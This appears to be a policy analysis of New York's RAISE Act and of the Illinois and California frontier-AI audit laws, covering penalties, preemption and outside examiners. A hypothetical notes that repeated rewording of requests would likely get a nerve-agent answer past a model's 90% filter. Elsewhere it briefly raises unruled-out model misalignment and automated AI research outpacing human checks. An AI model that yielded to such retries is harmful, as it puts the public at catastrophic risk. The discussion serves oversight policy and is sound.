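The Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the Act's threshold for a large developer, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, they are 0.002% and 0.006%. The repealed version of the law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), allowed penalties ten times as large, up to $10 million and $30 million, or 2% and 6% of revenue at the threshold.

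A company could treat these penalties as a cost of doing business. If skipping a month of promised safety tests let it release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $50 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, or 2% of the gain.

Besides the penalty, a lawsuit could expose a developer's internal warnings, frighten customers and give injured people evidence for their own claims. But these effects depend on the case becoming public and staying in the news, and a developer that settled early could avoid most of them. They add somewhat to deterrence, but not enough to make up for the small penalty.

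### Hypothetical 1: a test contradicts a published claim

Company A has $2 billion in revenue and has just released a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. In its transparency report, the company states, "Even without safeguards, the model cannot carry out a complete attack on a power company's network." The company lends the center the version without safeguards, under an agreement that lets the center publish its results. In a sealed copy of such a network, the model completes the attack in 9 of 50 attempts.

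The Act covers the company and the model. The "cannot" in the claim looks false, and the claim concerns catastrophic risk if such an attack could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. Attorney General Letitia James would need a power engineer to establish that. The results are public, so her office can use them without a subpoena.

Company A replies that it ran the same test twenty times and the model failed every time. If the true success rate was 18%, twenty failures in a row would happen only about 2% of the time. A better explanation than chance is that the center gave the model more time and better hacking tools. The dispute would then be about whether Company A could reasonably write "cannot" after twenty attempts with weaker tools. It could have truthfully written "did not succeed in twenty attempts", but even that would have been misleading if it knew the tools were inadequate.

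James subpoenas the test logs. If they show that the model succeeded three times in the week before the release, the case is strong, and the center's test matters mainly because it gave James a reason to investigate. If they show twenty genuine failures and a serious effort to design a fair test, the company may qualify for the exemption.

If James wins, Company A owes up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of its revenue. It can correct the report and keep selling the model.

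### Hypothetical 2: a dangerous model with accurate disclosures

Company B reports that its new model, without safeguards, can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and that its filters block 90% of requests for such help. Its framework allows a release at this level if the chief executive approves, which he or she has done. The company has registered, published everything the Act requires and sent DIGIT its risk summaries.

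The center tests the model and confirms every figure. If the model has an independent 10% chance of answering each request, someone who tries twenty differently worded requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer.

The Act covers Company B, and the center's evidence may be excellent, but the attorney general has no violation to sue over. The test helped the company by showing that its report was accurate. If someone used the model to kill sixty people, Company B could pay a penalty for failing to report the deaths, but not for releasing the model.

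James could turn to a different law, New York's FAIR Business Practices Act. It widened the state's consumer-protection law, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties and restitution under it, according to the National Law Review. The act covers unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so James could argue, though probably without success, that it is unfair to expose the public to a risk like this. The company would answer that it had disclosed the risk exactly as the legislature asked, and that the law is about how businesses treat the people they deal with.

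A lawsuit to stop the release before anyone is hurt would also be difficult, because courts usually want evidence of a concrete and imminent injury. Lawyers urge caution about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

Supporters of the Act's approach might accept this outcome. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because Company B told the truth, customers can avoid its model, DIGIT can recommend a change in the law and legislators can act on it. But a transparency report would not protect people near a nerve-agent attack, and legislators may take a year to respond to a model that is already on sale.

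### Federal challenges to enforcement

Even a sound case could fail if federal law overrode the RAISE Act. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed such a law, and there is no known lawsuit against the Act. A challenger may be waiting for it to take effect.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order does not directly ban states from enforcing their AI laws, although StateScoop described it that way. Besides calling for the task force to challenge state laws, it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some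 states are forging* (2026) found that states were still regulating AI six months after the order.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement with a different legal theory. The FTC said that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted", or overridden, to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC responded that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement also would not bind a court.

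Colorado's experience suggests that a lawsuit can weaken a state law without a ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado act, and the state replaced it in May before any court ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. New York could face similar pressure, although James has joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state AI laws and would presumably defend the Act.

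Unlike the president, Congress could stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably have suspended most of the RAISE Act. The draft also contained federal transparency and incident-reporting rules similar to New York's, as the legal research group LawAI noted. In mid-November, StateScoop still described it as a discussion draft.

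The draft's two sponsors have since put one part of it into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The RAISE Act's main duties fall under two of these areas. New York could argue that its obligations are not "new" if they took effect before the federal law, but a developer would surely contest that.

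In November, Trahan proposed a version more favorable to states, under which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. It is unclear whether New York's Act would count as more protective. The Act sets a strict 72-hour reporting deadline but requires no outside audit. A judge might compare the laws one duty at a time or as a whole, and the two methods could lead to different answers.

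LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

The bill would also give the federal government a power that New York lacks. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. If Company B's nerve-agent model met that standard, the federal government could restrict it even though all of the company's disclosures were accurate.

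Attorney General James could still use the center's findings without the RAISE Act, because the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, including New York's ban on deceptive business practices. If Company A had told customers that its model could not attack a power grid, for example, she could use the center's test in an ordinary consumer-protection case. She could not bring cases that depend on the RAISE Act's own duties, such as one against a company that ignored its framework without misleading anyone about it.

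## Laws and proposals that give outside examiners a legal role

In New York, an outsider can currently examine a frontier developer only if the developer agrees. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and California is setting up a system of approved examiners that companies can choose to use. A bill in New York would go further than either law.

### RAISE Act 2.0

Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the bill, S10731, at the end of October 2026. It would require state-licensed "frontier examiners", independent of the developers, to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

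The bill would require developers to assess their risks every 90 days, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. The current Act sets no minimum number of assessments. The bill would also have someone outside the company check the assessments.

The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. The current Act measures size by revenue, so a laboratory that spends $400 million a year on development but sells nothing is exempt from most of its duties. Under the new test, it would pass $1 billion in its third year. StateScoop describes the change as an expansion, so the spending test may supplement the revenue test instead of replacing it. If the bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, a company could still spend billions on very capable models that fall below it and not be covered.

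Covered companies would also report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up the development of later ones. The concern is that automated research could move faster than people can check whether the results are safe. A company would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.

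These reports would need careful definitions. If AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, runs half of its experiments and chooses a tenth of its research questions, the company could report any of the three figures as the automated share. An examiner could check how the company calculated its figure, but DIGIT would first have to decide which figure to require.

DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. That would be a big change for the office, which currently can't order a developer to pause anything. Such a limit would be hard to apply to a company that trains its models in Texas and sells them in New York. The company would probably argue that New York has no authority over a data center in another state.

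Under the bill, the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. This power would matter in a case like Company B's, where the nerve-agent model broke no rule because the company had described the danger accurately. A test confirming the danger could be the attorney general's main evidence.

Maximum fines would also rise. The current maximums are $1 million in total for a first violation and $3 million in total for later ones. According to BKReader, these would become $1 million and $3 million a day. A company that gained $50 million by skipping promised tests for thirty days could then owe $30 million for a first violation or $90 million for a later one.

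Neither StateScoop nor BKReader mentions the Binghamton center or reports who could get a license, who would choose and pay the examiners, or what records and models they could see. If universities can apply, the center would have much of the necessary expertise, but DIGIT would have to decide whether an organization that advises it on safety frameworks is independent enough to examine the same companies. Even with a license, the center might get little work if developers chose their own examiners.

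The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on 2 November. Bills that have not passed lapse when New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of the year, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, and its audits begin a year later.

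Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that every frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance each year. The developer presumably also pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

In these audits, the auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it promised. The law firm Akerman describes them as a check on whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols." Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), calls them "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models", which could wrongly suggest that the auditor mainly examines the models themselves.

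If a company's framework promised a 200-question virology test before every release, an Illinois auditor would look for the test logs, check that the company tested the right version of the model, and ask what happened after a high score. The auditor would not have to decide whether 200 questions were enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. A company that promised more could fail if it missed a deadline.

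The Illinois law sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the audit results, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. A bad audit does not automatically lead to a fine. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same maximums as in New York.

Those penalties are small for a large developer, but an audit makes violations more likely to be discovered. An auditor in Illinois will look at a company's records every year whether or not anything has gone wrong, while New York's attorney general may never have a reason to ask for them.

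The first draft of the RAISE Act included an audit requirement, but it was removed before either house voted. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) incorrectly says that New York "had initially passed a similar audit requirement" and then removed it.

### California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Akerman noted in June that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers comply.

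California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September that could eventually give outside examiners a legal role. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

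Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside examiner. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, calls that measure's framework "voluntary". The state will decide which organizations are qualified, and a developer that wants an assessment can approach one of them. Each organization must send an annual report to the agency and the legislature, so lawmakers will get some information about the assessments, though they can't order one.

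An early draft of SB 813 would have given the results more legal weight. Private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The summary of the enacted law includes no such presumption.

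After the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It requires the agency to publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The rules for auditors are due by 1 December 2027.

The order also called for advice on much tougher requirements. One would make every large developer host a verification organization inside its laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations. This would resemble METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that the company could not decline it. Another would have outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order directs state agencies and does not itself impose these requirements on developers. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted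 that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors. Under this plan, an examiner could fault a company for having a poor framework as well as for breaking it.

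California's legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Newsom leaves office soon, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

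### How the arrangements compare

| | Who chooses and pays the examiner | What the examiner checks | Who sees the result | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York now | The developer chooses, if it wants an examiner; payment depends on the agreement | Whatever the two sides agree on | Depends on the agreement, though large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | No automatic consequence; the attorney general can sue if the company broke its framework or misled the public |
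| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill) | The state licenses examiners; who hires and pays them is unclear | Safety practices and risk assessments | Unclear | DIGIT could limit computing; the attorney general could seek court orders or daily fines |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer chooses and presumably pays | Whether the company complied, including with its own framework | Rules require reporting and publication | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
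| California now | The developer, if it wants an examiner; the state will approve organizations | Risks of AI systems, or compliance with state law | The agency and legislature get yearly reports from verification organizations | Recommendations to the company, but no automatic penalty |

The Binghamton center fits none of the last three rows. It has state support and a public purpose, which California's verification organizations may lack, but developers in New York have no legal obligations to it. Even a small Illinois auditor without a supercomputer will have a stronger claim to see a company's test logs.

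### The case for mandatory examination

Gounardes argues that recent incidents show "we can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves". Ben Snyder is director of state policy at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. He told StateScoop that much of what regulators know about the risks comes from what companies volunteer or from employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers for it. He wants examiners with the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them".

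Snyder cited the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which he said outside researchers had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. The company had let them in under public pressure, but it still controlled how much they could learn. An examiner with a legal right to the records could continue requesting information.

Even someone who thinks the law should require only transparency has a reason to support compliance audits. The RAISE Act relies on companies keeping the promises in their frameworks, and companies can easily make promises that nobody checks. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift away from relying on developers' own documents and reports.

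Not all of the companies oppose the idea. NYU Stern describes "a fierce tech lobby" against the Illinois law, but notes that Anthropic was not part of it. A developer that already pays for careful testing may welcome a rule that makes its competitors do the same.

### Objections and replies

If a thorough yearly examination took twenty specialists at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million. That is about 2% of revenue for a company just above Illinois's $500 million threshold, but 0.02% for one with $50 billion in revenue. Cost is therefore a reasonable argument for exempting small developers, as Illinois does, but a weak one for exempting the largest.

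A shortage of examiners may be a bigger problem than their fees. Few people understand frontier models well enough to challenge the engineers who built them, and AI companies compete to hire the few who do. If a law required examinations before there were enough examiners, companies would face long delays or superficial reviews. Illinois has about eighteen months between signing its law and starting the audits. The Binghamton center could help even if it never examines a company, because one of its announced tasks is to train AI safety experts.

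Another objection is that the science of testing is too immature to support legal requirements. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and still could not confidently rule out misalignment. A less candid examiner might have certified Anthropic anyway, and the public might have trusted the certificate. A requirement based on today's tests could also keep companies running them after better ones appeared.

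A compliance audit avoids much of this problem, because whether a company ran a test is an ordinary factual question. But the public learns little from such an audit about whether the model is safe. It may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

The state could counter that by setting minimum standards for frameworks, as California's recommendations propose. New York's *Senate Bill S10456* would do so, but it is still in committee. Minimum standards bring back the scientific problem of deciding what counts as a good enough test. Still, a state could start with modest ones, such as requiring a company to name its tests, state the passing scores and repeat a test when the result is close to the passing score.

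Examiners who see a company's unreleased model, security arrangements and test questions could also leak them by accident, sell them or take them to a rival. The state can reduce this risk by having examiners work on the company's premises and machines, which California's option of embedding them would allow. Licensing would help too, if examiners could lose their licenses for breaching confidentiality. Some risk would remain, but companies already accept it when they bring in evaluators they choose themselves.

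The objection that state rules conflict is stronger for some duties than for others. Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". Crowell & Moring is closer to right on frameworks and incident reports, where the laws are very similar. The audit is the main exception, as DLA Piper points out, and new laws would widen the differences there. A developer could need an independent auditor for Illinois, a licensed examiner for New York and, if the new proposals pass, an approved organization for California.

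States could deal with most of this by accepting one another's examinations. One firm could qualify in all three states, visit the company once, and write one report with a short supplement for each state. None of the coverage of RAISE Act 2.0 mentions such an arrangement, and the sponsors would do well to add one.

The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan federal bill that would restrict new state obligations, would also require independent audits under national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have one set of audit rules, but states could lose the ability to require stricter ones.

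Opponents may also object to the discretion the New York bill gives officials. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticized the 2025 bill for letting the attorney general decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". Hochul and the legislature later removed the bill's ban on risky releases, but DIGIT's proposed power over computing raises a similar concern. An official could halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of a disputed forecast. The company could challenge the order in court, but a competitor might move ahead before it won. The legislature could require DIGIT to publish its reasons and have the limit expire after, say, thirty days unless a judge extended it.

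An examiner can be formally independent of a developer and still depend on it for business. In Illinois, an auditor that writes a harsh report may not get next year's contract. A developer could also interview several firms and hire the one that seems least demanding. State licensing would screen out incompetent examiners but would not remove the incentive to be lenient. New York could remove most of that incentive by having DIGIT assign examiners and bill the developers, much as the department already plans to bill them for the cost of running the Act.

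### Hochul's plans for 2027

Hochul said on 24 November, as she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, that AI regulation would be a key topic in her State of the State address in January (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). At the center's launch two weeks earlier, she had promised proposals to expand the state's AI safety laws, and in September she had raised the idea of a "kill switch".

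None of these statements commits her to licensed examiners, limits on computing or any other part of RAISE Act 2.0. Her record doesn't show whether she would support it either. She signed the toy ban after vetoing another bill to regulate AI (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). In 2025 she agreed to the RAISE Act only after replacing most of its text with language from California's law.

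New York weakened its bill to follow California at the time, but following California again would mean mandatory testing, outside verification and emergency shutdowns if California's new governor and legislature adopt the November recommendations. Hochul could also propose a narrower measure that builds on what New York already has, such as giving the center a legal right to test models before release. She has not said whether her proposals will involve the center.
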